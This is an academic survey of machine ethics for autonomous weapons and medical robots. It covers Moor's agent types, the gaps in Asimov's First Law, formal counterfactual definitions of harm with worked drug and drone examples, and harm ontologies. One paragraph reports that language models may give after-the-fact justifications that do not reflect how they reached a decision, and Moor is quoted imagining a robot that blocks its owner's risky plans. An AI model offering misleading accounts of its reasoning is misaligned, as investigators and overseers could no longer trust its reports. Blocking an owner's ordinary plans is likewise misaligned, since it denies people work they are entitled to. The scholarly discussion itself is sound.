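# Coding judgements about harm into lethal and medical robots, and into law

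## Harm, machine ethics and the two kinds of robot

Machine ethics, which belongs partly to philosophy and partly to computer science, studies how to make machines whose own choices satisfy moral requirements. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, distinguish it from the older ethics of technology. The ethics *of* robots concerns what people may build and do with them, while an ethics *for* robots consists of the rules that should govern a robot's behaviour when no person is supervising it. Almost anyone drawing up such rules would include one against harming people. That rule is especially hard to apply to weapons that select their own targets and to medical robots, which range from hospital machines to devices smaller than a cell. A weapon works by doing harm and a surgical robot has to cut people open, so neither can follow a rule that simply bans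 injury.

Machine ethics is a fairly young field. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Mitchell Waldrop first used the term in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. The AAAI, a society for AI research, held a symposium on the subject in 2005, which led to an edited volume called *Machine Ethics* in 2011.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins tell this history to object to the project. They argue that engineers already know how to deal with dangerous machines. A lawnmower has a guard over its blade, a lift door has a sensor, and nobody runs a chainsaw in a daycare centre. If the aim is to stop robots injuring people, a robot that succeeds should be called "safe", because "moral" claims too much. They also distinguish working in a morally charged place from holding a moral role there. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls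 for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but the human operator still makes the decision. This is a good objection to moral reasoning in vacuum cleaners, but it has less force against a surgical robot, which couldn't do its job if a guard kept its blade off people. Somebody has to specify which cuts are acceptable, and that specification contains a moral judgement even if it is treated as safety engineering.

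### Moor's four kinds of agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much of the moral decision-making happens inside them. His examples are mostly domestic, but there are others in weapons and medicine.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose operation helps or hurts people, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Moor gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A landmine that explodes under anything heavy enough is also one, as is a hospital thermometer, since a false reading can lead to the wrong treatment.

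An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations in its design, usually as safety features. Cash machines check the balance before paying out, and aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when they are too near the ground. A landmine that deactivates itself after a set number of days is also an implicit ethical agent, and so is an infusion pump that will not deliver more than a fixed dose. Neither device represents the reason for its limit.

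An *explicit ethical agent* would identify the morally relevant facts in many different situations, apply general principles to them, and work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Among weapons, the closest example is the ethical governor, a software component that checks a weapon's proposed action against coded rules and can block it. The closest medical example is MedEthEx, a rule-based program that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson described in 2007. It applies four principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice) and produces recommendations whose logic a person can trace step by step (Brophy, 2025, *Black Box Deployed*). MedEthEx only gives advice, but Moor is willing to count a computer adviser as an explicit ethical agent.

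A *full ethical agent*, such as a soldier or a surgeon, makes moral judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought robots were unlikely to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

He wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents because he thought full agency was too speculative a goal and implicit agency too modest. Progress has been slow. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications as implicit agents and regards explicit agency as still largely a research programme. One reason is that moral theories give competing instructions when written as rules. Computation is also an obstacle because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the number of people affected and the number of possible outcomes.

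Large language models fit Moor's scheme badly. They can discuss moral principles in cases they have never met, which looks like explicit agency. But Brophy points out that a model often produces its explanation after its answer, and that the explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Moor proposed to test a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions, so a language model might pass that test without acting *from* any principle. Brophy accepts this and would judge such systems by their behaviour and by whether their reasons withstand public scrutiny. That may be enough for a customer-service chatbot, but after a wrongful killing, investigators need to know what caused the robot to fire, and a plausible reason composed afterwards could mislead them.

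### What the First Law leaves open

Anderson and Anderson (2011) observe that people who hear what machine ethics is about often reply that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov has already supplied the rules. Asimov introduced his First Law of Robotics in the story "Liar!" in May 1941 and stated all three laws in "Runaround" in March 1942 (*Laws of Robotics*, Encyclopedia of Science Fiction). Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The other two laws require obedience and self-preservation, but the First Law overrides both.

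Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, treated the law as a specification that a programmer might have to implement, and found much missing, including any account of harm. Their construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and the law does not settle whether it has injured anyone before a driver crashes. Hutler and colleagues add smaller cases. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps a woman's toe has inconvenienced her, while a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away an old man's cane may put him in hospital. They would also count emotional harm, since elderly people become attached to robotic pets. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask about personal data, which a home robot can leak and a stranger can use for blackmail. They draw the awkward conclusion that if leaked data is harm, and any machine capable of harm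 needs moral reasoning, then an internet-connected kettle needs it too. A usable rule needs an operational definition of harm, one that specifies what a machine should measure or compute, and there are several competing definitions.

Moor notes that the inaction clause might oblige robots built to serve their owners to roam the world preventing injuries instead, and that a robot assistant might block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Weld and Etzioni avoided this with a much narrower rule called "dont-disturb". A programmer lists conditions that matter, such as "no file disappears without a backup", and the software must never make a true condition false. It has no duty to repair a condition that is already false when it starts work. The rule outranks orders, so a program told to free disk space must refuse if it can only do so by destroying files that have no backup.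 A weaker rule, "restore", requires the program to tidy up after itself, but a direct order can override it.

Under the narrow rule, unlike the First Law, a programmer can add any number of dont-disturb conditions without creating a contradiction, because a machine that does nothing breaks none of them. This depends on a large simplification, which Weld and Etzioni state openly: the machine has complete and correct information about the starting situation, and nothing else in the world causes any change. In a hospital or a war, other people are acting and the sick and wounded are getting worse, so people can be harmed when the machine does nothing. If the rule also included the First Law's inaction clause, the machine would not always be permitted to refuse to act.

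A robot can therefore face a choice in which every option harms someone. Suppose an armed drone locates a crew about to fire rockets at a town, and a family lives beside the launch site. A strike would kill the family, but holding fire would let the crew attack the town. The First Law forbids both and gives no way to rank them. A surgical robot faces a similar problem if the patient starts to bleed during an operation and both continuing and stopping are dangerous. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz holds that any ordinary situation can turn into such a dilemma. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who quote him, find this claim too vague to guide a designer because it does not specify how autonomous the robot is or which harms are at issue.

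### Harming, wronging and allowing

Philosophers have long distinguished *harming* people, which means leaving them worse off, from *wronging* them, which means failing in something one owes them. A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix from a competent adult who has refused the operation wrongs the patient, even though the patient may well end up healthier. Software that counted only injuries would miss this wrong and record the operation as a success.

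Doing harm differs from allowing it. Many people think it worse to push a man into a river than to walk past while he drowns. The distinction is less clear once somebody has taken on a task, as robots are built to do. Hutler and colleagues describe a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from the incision. They hold that the robot has caused the resulting infection, not merely allowed it, because removing the sponge was part of the job it had begun. They conclude that designers must define a "sphere of responsibility" for each robot. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, though it may be responsible for phoning for help if its sensors can detect the fall.

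*Non-maleficence* is the principle that an agent should not cause harm, and *beneficence* is the duty to do good. The two can conflict, as when a surgeon considers a risky operation to save a patient's limb. Success would benefit the patient, but failure might leave the patient worse off than before. Hutler and colleagues say that non-maleficence weighs against operating. Many patients would want the attempt made, which suggests that non-maleficence cannot be the machine's only rule. Hutler and colleagues do not claim that it should be, and they call it a floor. They interpret it strictly, as forbidding killing one person even to save five. Asimov's First Law merges the two principles by forbidding harm and requiring its prevention in the same sentence.

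Even a minimum rule against causing harm is hard to code. A surgical robot has to make an incision without nicking an artery, though both the incision and the nick would be wounds. Hutler and colleagues first describe the incision as an acceptable harm and soon afterwards as no harm at all. A surgeon can work with that ambiguity, but a programmer has to choose one description. Software that classifies the incision as an acceptable harm still adds it to the total, which can change a later decision, whereas software that classifies it as no harm leaves it out.

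### Where the decision is made

These machines differ a good deal in who or what makes the harmful decision, and when. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its software decides on each target at the time, within limits that people set before launch. A remotely piloted drone may navigate by itself, but a person decides to fire. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) thought that autonomous battlefield robots might still be years away. By 2023, Hutler and colleagues mentioned their deployment in combat as fact. Lin and colleagues wanted a weapon that broke the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, rather than a morally perfect one. They thought this standard was low but still worth reaching.

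Care robots lift patients, monitor vital signs, issue medication reminders and raise alarms. Their software makes the small decisions and, in a sensible design, passes the difficult ones to a nurse. With most surgical robots now in hospitals, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console and makes the decisions during the operation. More autonomous designs would move some of those decisions into software, so programmers would have to decide in advance how the robot should handle risks to the patient.

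A medical nanorobot is a device of molecular to cellular size that senses, moves or releases a drug in the body; engineers call the larger ones microrobots. A typical design is a carrier that opens when it binds to a particular molecule on a cell. The designer weighs the benefit to the patient against the risk when choosing that molecule, and the device itself makes no such judgement. A healthy cell that carries the same molecule can therefore set it off. An activation against a cell or person that the designer meant to spare is called a *false trigger*. In Moor's terms, the nanorobot is an implicit agent at most. Among military devices, it is probably most like a landmine, whose maker also decided in advance what would set it off, and less like a drone with a camera and a computer.

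### How far the comparison goes

Weapons and medical robots are worth studying together because both may have to cause one harm to prevent another, and both take over part of a regulated task from a professional. For the medical case, Hutler and colleagues propose the Partnership Principle, under which people may not work with an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe that it will not violate their own moral and legal obligations. A surgeon cannot escape a duty to the patient by delegating a cut to a robot. The same reasoning seems to cover a commander who delegates a strike, although Hutler and colleagues argue mainly from healthcare and admit that the principle may not hold everywhere.

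The obligations differ, however, which weakens the comparison. A patient can usually consent to an operation and stands to gain from it, whereas a bystander in a war has not agreed to the risk of a strike and gets no benefit from it. A surgeon's incision is a harm accepted in order to help the patient, while a weapon is meant to injure its target. The strict form of non-maleficence that Hutler and colleagues recommend for hospitals could not govern a weapon, because the law of war allows some civilian deaths if they are not excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

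Medicine also has hard cases. An unconscious patient cannot consent, a person with dementia may consent to something and resist it an hour later, and a volunteer in an early drug trial may take the risk for the sake of future patients. These people are somewhat closer to the bystander's position, but they still have a doctor whose duty is to them. The bystander has no one with that duty, and any protection the weapon's rules give must come from people on the side that launched it.

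## Defining harm so that a machine can compute it

Whether a surgeon's incision counts as a harm depends on what one compares it with. A patient with a fresh wound in her abdomen is worse off than she was a minute ago, but better off than she would be with a burst appendix. Under the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off had nobody performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. A successful appendix operation therefore does not harm the patient overall, even though it leaves a wound, but nicking an artery during the operation does, because she would have been better off without the nick.

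In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the account into a formula that software can evaluate. Read literally, the account always compares an action with doing nothing, which works badly for judging a doctor who negligently does nothing. The formula instead requires the user to name a *default* action for comparison, such as giving a placebo when the question is about a drug, or giving the standard treatment when the question is about a doctor. They define counterfactual harm as how much worse off a person is than she would have been under the default.

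### Replaying the same patient

A machine cannot observe what would have happened, so it has to calculate it from a *causal model*. The model contains variables, such as the treatment, the patient's relevant genes and her survival, and an equation that calculates each variable from its causes. The equations start from background factors that nothing else in the model influences. To find out how a patient would have fared on another treatment, the machine keeps her background factors the same, overwrites the treatment and recalculates the equations. This compares outcomes for the same patient, whereas a clinical trial compares treated people with other people who went untreated.

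For an action *a* and a default *ā*, the expected harm is

E[harm] = Σ P(y, y′) × max{0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)}

Here y is the outcome of the action, and y′ is the outcome the same person would have had under the default. The causal model gives P(y, y′), the probability of that pair, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum runs over every pair. Because of the "max", a pair adds to the total only if the person would have done better under the default, so one patient's benefit cannot offset another's injury. The full version also accounts for context, such as the patient's medical history.

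Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues assert, without citing a survey, that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

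In their model, three traits occur independently among patients: 50% are robust enough to survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, so expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment and would have lived without it. Out of 100 patients on treatment 1, 20 die because they are both resistant and not robust. All of them would have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. On treatment 2, the 20 allergic patients die. Half of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.1.

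The same model gives the benefits. Treatment 1 saves 30 people who would otherwise have died. Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10, also a net gain of 30. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A machine that maximises expected utility responds only to the net figure, so it has no reason to prefer one treatment to the other.

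### Paying to avoid harm

To make the machine choose treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm. The machine maximises U − λh, where h is the harm and λ (lambda) is its *harm aversion*, the extra weight it gives to harm over an equal benefit. It gives harm no extra weight when λ is 0, and requires two units of benefit for every unit of harm when λ is 1.

Any λ above zero breaks the tie between the two treatments. The size of λ matters when the less harmful treatment saves fewer patients. A third treatment with 85% survival and an expected harm of 0.1 would score 0.85 − 0.1λ, against 0.8 for treatment 1, so the machine would choose it only if λ were below 0.5. Above that, the machine would choose treatment 1, allowing five more deaths in every hundred patients to avoid ten that the third treatment would cause.

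Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues imagine Alice, who has invested $80 and can expect a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the $10 trade at any penalty setting. It either enlarges the investment or, if the penalty is high enough, cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, penalises only the losses that it adds. It makes the $10 trade, but only once the weight on that penalty, λ, reaches about 12. At any lower setting it multiplies Alice's investment by twenty, so calling a machine "harm-averse" is not very informative without the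 value of λ.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on the antipsychotic aripiprazole. From a meta-analysis of randomised trials, they took a dose-response curve that relates the daily dose to the improvement in symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient suffered harm if she would have improved more without the drug. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Compared with 19.3 mg, a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the improvement.

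But the harm was very small to begin with. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm at 19.3 mg of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. This is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. The calculation leaves out side effects, the usual reason for prescribing less of a drug, and nobody tested the recommended doses on patients. The study shows that the method runs on a realistic model and can change its recommendation, but it is weak evidence that patients would be better off.

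### What a trial cannot measure

The drug study also relied on an assumption that no trial can check about how the same patient would have responded to two different doses. A trial of treatment 2 would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. Those figures are compatible with very different amounts of harm, as the following table shows for 100 patients.

| | Live either way | Treatment saves | Treatment kills | Die either way |
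|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm (as with treatment 1) | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 in the example | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Most possible harm | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

In every row, 50 people survive untreated and 80 survive with treatment. The treatment killed at most the 20 people who die on it, and may have killed none. The data fit any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, and a larger trial would only measure the two survival rates more precisely.

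Richens and colleagues prove that every objective based only on actions and outcomes will push a machine towards the greater harm under some change in the environment, provided that the person affected cares about outcomes and the machine has at least two alternatives to the default. Suppose a programmer tries to avoid causal models by training a machine on outcomes alone, with an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. The penalty works as long as treatment 2 is the harmful one. If the underlying biology changed so that treatment 1 became more harmful, while all the survival rates stayed the same, the penalty would push the machine towards treatment 1. Retraining would not help, because the new data would look exactly like the old. The theorem does not show how often such a change would occur in a hospital.

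Some statisticians take the same fact as a reason to leave counterfactuals out of medical decisions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) criticise the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, and his collaborators. They object to making a treatment depend on an outcome that nobody could ever observe, and call the approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule of treating if treatment improves the average outcome.

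One reply is to use bounds. Richens and colleagues point out that a machine without a causal model can still calculate the largest harm that its data allow, and a cautious machine could act on that figure. This approach claims no more than the data support, but the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it loses the difference between them that motivated the definition. If λ were above 1.5, the machine would also withhold treatment 1, because 0.8 − 0.2λ would fall below the 0.5 that untreated patients get, even though treatment 1 never kills anyone. Medical knowledge can narrow the range. If post-mortems traced every death on treatment 1 to the disease, and doctors had good reason to think that the drug never made the disease worse, the upper bound would drop to zero.

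Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, raise a different worry, which would remain even if counterfactuals were observable. When the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally let more people die than a policy based on survival rates. The choice between treatment 1 and the imaginary third treatment is an example. Mueller and Pearl defend the extra weight as an interpretation of "first, do no harm", but Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics or legal practice naturally supports it. A patient might reasonably prefer the 85% chance of living, whatever the cause of death in the remaining cases.

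Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) narrows the dispute. They derive a general result that the two ways of analysing harm always agree on whether there is any, and conclude that the two camps would make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". Those settings presumably exclude choices that accept more deaths overall so that the doctor causes fewer.

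More recently, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives the counterfactual approach from axioms for rational choice and concludes that it is a coherent way to make decisions. On this view, patients, doctors and lawmakers should decide whether to care about what would have happened, and statisticians should not rule it out. This is a good answer to the charge that the preference is irrational. But a machine that uses this approach still needs a way to calculate the harm, and Dawid and Senn's objection on that point still applies.

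### A second killer, and a gift withheld

Philosophers have found cases in which the counterfactual comparative account seems to give the wrong answer even when every fact is known. One kind is *pre-emption*, in which a second cause would have produced the same result a little later. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a military example. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps lie close together, one full of refugees and the other full of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell the camps apart, and it bombs the refugees.

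If the drone had held fire, the rebels would have killed the same people. The refugees are therefore no worse off than under the default, so the basic formula gives a harm of zero, which hardly anyone would accept.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by counting only some of the routes from an action to its result. In this case, they calculate what would have happened without the bomb if the rebels had still done what they actually did, which was not to kill the refugees. The refugees would have survived, so the bomb harmed them. Richens and colleagues call this the *direct* harm, as opposed to the *total* harm that the basic formula measures.

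Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives a modeller too much freedom, because no rule determines which routes to count. Richens and colleagues think the freedom is necessary, and defend it with two stories that have identical causal models. In the first, a pickpocket takes $1 from Bob, which happens to stop a better thief from taking $2. In the second, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and a distant rifleman who can't reach the captor shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Many people would judge that the pickpocket harmed Bob and the rifleman did not. Direct harm gives the expected answer only for the pickpocket, and total harm only for the rifleman. The stories make it doubtful that one formula could cover every case. But an army that could choose between the measures after a strike would have an obvious motive to choose total harm, so somebody would need to choose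 one beforehand.

The other standard problem is *failure to benefit*. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the unmodified account implies that she harmed him, when she only failed to do him a favour. The default avoids this result. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the natural default is that she keeps the clubs, and the harm is zero. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be that she hands them over, and keeping them would harm him. Likewise, a passer-by with no duty of care does no harm by this measure if he leaves a sick man untreated, though he may still have behaved very badly.

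### Harm as causing a shortfall

Beckers and colleagues prefer to build a fuller theory of causation into the definition. It is *contrastive*, meaning that one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Suppose somebody took action x, and outcome o followed. Then x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** Both x and o actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes x to x′, the outcome becomes o′, which is different from o.
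- **AC3.** x has no superfluous parts, so no smaller part of it would do as the cause.

The definition of harm adds a *default utility*, d. This is a level of welfare, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. With u for the person's utility, x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which both of these hold:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default level.
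- **H2.** For some outcome o′, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is *strict* if a further condition holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with nothing else held fixed.

The drone case satisfies AC2, because the refugees live if we remove the bomb while holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them. If the default level is being alive, H1 also holds, and the drone harmed them.

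H3 separates strict harm from harm that prevented something worse. In another of their examples, an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path. The maker's standard gives a human driver ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away, so the software steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. By H1 and H2 the car harmed Bob, but H3 fails, so the harm was not strict, and the maker can argue that it was justified. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes that third option, the harm becomes strict. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option, but a court cannot use it to decide who is right.

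To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

QH = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take the largest value over all the alternatives for which the causal conditions hold. In words, harm is how far the outcome falls short of the default level, or of the best contrasting outcome if that is lower. A person cannot suffer harm by missing something that was never available.

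For treatments 1 and 2, this gives harms of 0.16 and 0.2, where Richens and colleagues have 0 and 0.1. On treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease, and four fifths of them would have lived on treatment 2. Since the default level is being cured, Beckers and colleagues count the deaths that treatment 2 would have prevented as harm. Treatment 2 itself kills 20% of patients. Half of them would have died of the disease anyway, but Beckers and colleagues count all of these deaths as harm because the drug killed the patients first.

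The two groups disagree about what a treatment should be compared with when deciding whether it does harm. Beckers and colleagues think it absurd to take "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. That would be a serious fault in a machine that only minimised harm, but the rule of Richens and colleagues also counts survival, and would choose no treatment over treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. Richens and colleagues find it just as odd to say that treatment 1 does harm, since it never makes anybody worse off than the disease would. Reports on medicines normally compare patients who took the drug with patients who took a placebo, and seldom with patients who each received the best drug for them.

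Each definition works better in some cases. The default utility works well when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If harm is instead measured against a default action, and that action is whatever the guidelines recommend, the doctor has taken the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do, and that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. That works, but someone has to choose the appropriate comparison.

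The fuller theory of causation also produces false positives. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river that two enemy snipers are watching. One sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. He would have died whatever the officer did. But AC2 allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

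Comparing an outcome with a default level can also miss a harm that somebody else has repaired. Suppose Alice steals from Bob's account and a colleague pays him back in full, so that he ends up with his original balance. If that balance is the default, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Under the path-based measure of Richens and colleagues, Alice's direct harm is the sum she stole.

Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, computing time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, because the machine has to search through combinations of facts to hold fixed. They expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug study had a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which no program can list one by one. Their formula is easier to use for a learning system that adjusts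 a dose. The causal definition seems better for an inquiry into a single death with a handful of possible causes, provided the investigators watch for cases like the officer's.

### Choosing the default

Both definitions leave the default to the user, and the choice can reverse a decision. In a medical case from *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take medication that keeps her stable without curing her (worth 0.5), or have an operation that will either cure her (worth 1) or kill her (worth 0). If the operation has a 10% risk of death and the default is full health, the medication leaves her 0.5 short of the default, while the operation has an expected shortfall of only 0.1, so a machine that minimises harm will operate. Beckers and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable default if she has taken the medication for years and is used to it. The medication then does no harm and the operation has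 an expected harm of 0.05, so the machine will keep her on the medication.

The probabilities and the value of each outcome are the same in both versions. Only the judgement about how much health she can reasonably expect has changed. The lower default has some merit, since many people with a tolerable condition would not risk death to improve it. But it also means that a patient whom the hospital has left half-treated for long enough loses her claim to a cure in the machine's calculation. A programmer who set the default to 0.5 would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that she should lose it.

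With weapons, the default can determine whose deaths count as harm. In the earlier dilemma of the rocket crew, the town and the family beside the launch site, if the default action is to hold fire, a strike harms the family, but holding fire harms nobody, because the deaths in the town are only a failure to benefit. If the default action is to defend the town, holding fire harms the townspeople, but a strike doesn't count as harming the family, even though it kills them, because it is the default. Using staying alive as the default utility avoids both results, since either choice then harms someone, but it does not help with weighing the family against the town.

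### Whether to keep the concept

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such puzzles that the concept of harm is not worth repairing. In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), which Beckers and colleagues quote, he called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with concepts that raise fewer problems. He considered pre-emption and failure to benefit the most serious problems for the comparative account, and no alternative had won much support.

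The alternatives are not obviously better. One approach makes no comparison and defines harming as causing a bad state such as pain, disease, disability or death. This would suit programmers, who could give a robot a list of such states, and harm ontologies similarly catalogue harms for a robot to recognise. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot has harmed the winner, who is still rich and in no bad state. Another approach defines harm as the loss of something good. It cannot distinguish a patient killed by the doctor from one killed by the disease, and a machine that must control its own conduct needs that distinction.

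Both groups of computer scientists think that Bradley gave up too early. Theorists of causation had encountered pre-emption long before, and had developed formal ways of dealing with it that philosophers of harm had not used. Defaults deal with the problem of failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues add that people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default, and that a formal model makes this explicit. Their disagreement might be about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed her.

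These answers are convincing about the individual puzzles but less so as a defence of harm as a single concept. Richens and colleagues admit that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer until somebody specifies a default and the routes that count. Beckers and colleagues need a default level and a list of the available options, and accept that reasonable people will choose them differently. This work gives a programmer a small family of precise quantities, including direct harm, total harm and the shortfall from a chosen level. Although everyone involved still calls these harm, they are fairly close to the replacement Bradley asked for.

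## Getting a robot to recognise harm around it

Every formula for harm starts from a list of possible outcomes, with a value for each. A robot on a hospital ward has no such list and must work out what could hurt whom from camera images and readings from its joints. Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, breaks the opening clause of Asimov's First Law into three questions a robot would have to answer: what a human being is, how one gets injured, and what is injurious to one. Ordinary image-recognition software can label a person and a knife in the same picture, but the labels do not record that the knife is a danger to the person.

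### Four challenges

Hutler, Greenberg and colleagues divide the work of building a robot that does no harm into conceptual, technical, moral and political challenges.

The conceptual challenge is to define the robot's sphere of responsibility, which depends on its body, its sensors and its job. If a designer gives the care robot that cannot climb stairs a better microphone, its responsibilities grow, because it can then hear a fall upstairs and phone for help. Responsibility also depends on who is at risk. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may not be responsible when a competent adult does something risky. To decide whether to step in, the robot would then need to estimate the person's competence. This is in tension with their doubt, in the same article, about letting robots judge whether a patient's decision is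 autonomous.

Designers face the technical challenge of cataloguing the ways people can come to harm and detecting them in time, and the moral challenge of picking out the harms that matter in the task at hand. A surgical robot may not be able to tell a planned incision from a nicked artery by camera alone, because the same blade makes both cuts, perhaps millimetres apart. It also needs the plan of the operation and a map of the patient's arteries. The robot should recognise the incision as part of a permitted task, without calculating whether each cut is worth it. Hutler and colleagues stress that this differs from a doctor's weighing of risks and benefits. They want people who know the job, such as nurses and surgical assistants, to help design these machines.

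The political challenge concerns trade-offs that Hutler and colleagues would leave to democratic institutions. One of their examples is facial recognition, which involves some loss of privacy. This trade-off arises even in a task as simple as handing out biscuits, because a robot that recognises a resident's face can look up her allergies and avoid giving her something unsafe.

### From an object to a hazard

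To meet the technical challenge, one of the group was developing a *harm ontology* in 2023. This is a structured list of harms, with the objects, properties and vulnerabilities that produce them. It takes the form of a knowledge graph, a network in which each node stands for a thing or a property and each link for a relation between two of them. The robot would use it in four steps:

1. Computer vision identifies the objects in the scene.
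2. The software attaches properties to each object, such as "hot" or "sharp", and the graph links these to possible hazards.
3. Computer vision also identifies the people present, along with their vulnerabilities.
4. Where an object's property matches a person's vulnerability, the software infers a hazard to that person.

In a hypothetical example, a care robot carries a tray with a mug of fresh tea, a peanut biscuit and a blood-pressure tablet into the day room of a nursing home. Rosa, a resident with a peanut allergy, is sitting by the window, and a visitor's three-year-old son, Sam, is playing on the floor.

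| Object | Property | Vulnerability | Inferred hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug of tea | Liquid close to boiling | Sam has thin skin and pulls at things within reach | Sam scalds himself |
| Biscuit | Contains peanut | Rosa has a peanut allergy | Rosa has an allergic reaction |
| Tablet | Drug at an adult dose | Sam puts things in his mouth | Sam poisons himself |

The tablet is a hazard to Sam but not to Rosa, whose doctor prescribed it. Hutler and colleagues therefore treat dangerousness as an inference that relates facts about an object to facts about a particular person, rather than as an intrinsic property of the object. The robot can then compare actions. If it puts the tray on a high shelf, Sam is safe from the tea and the tablet, but Rosa can still reach the biscuit.

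This reasoning is easy once somebody has filled in the table, but filling it in would be hard for a robot. An ordinary camera cannot measure the temperature of tea or detect peanut inside a biscuit, and Rosa's allergy is recorded in her medical file. If the software mistakes the tablet for a mint, the robot will get no warning of poisoning from the graph, however complete it is.

Hutler and colleagues want the ontology to cover non-physical harms as well: financial, psychological and reputational harm, harm to a person's dignity, and the loss of objects people value for aesthetic or cultural reasons. If the mug in the day room had belonged to Rosa's late husband, the robot would have a reason not to drop it even when it was empty and nobody was near.

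### Finding the features in verbs

In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose to find the properties that belong in the graph by analysing "thick harm verbs" such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates something. Saying that a man poisoned his neighbour, for example, describes roughly how the harm came about and implies that it was bad.

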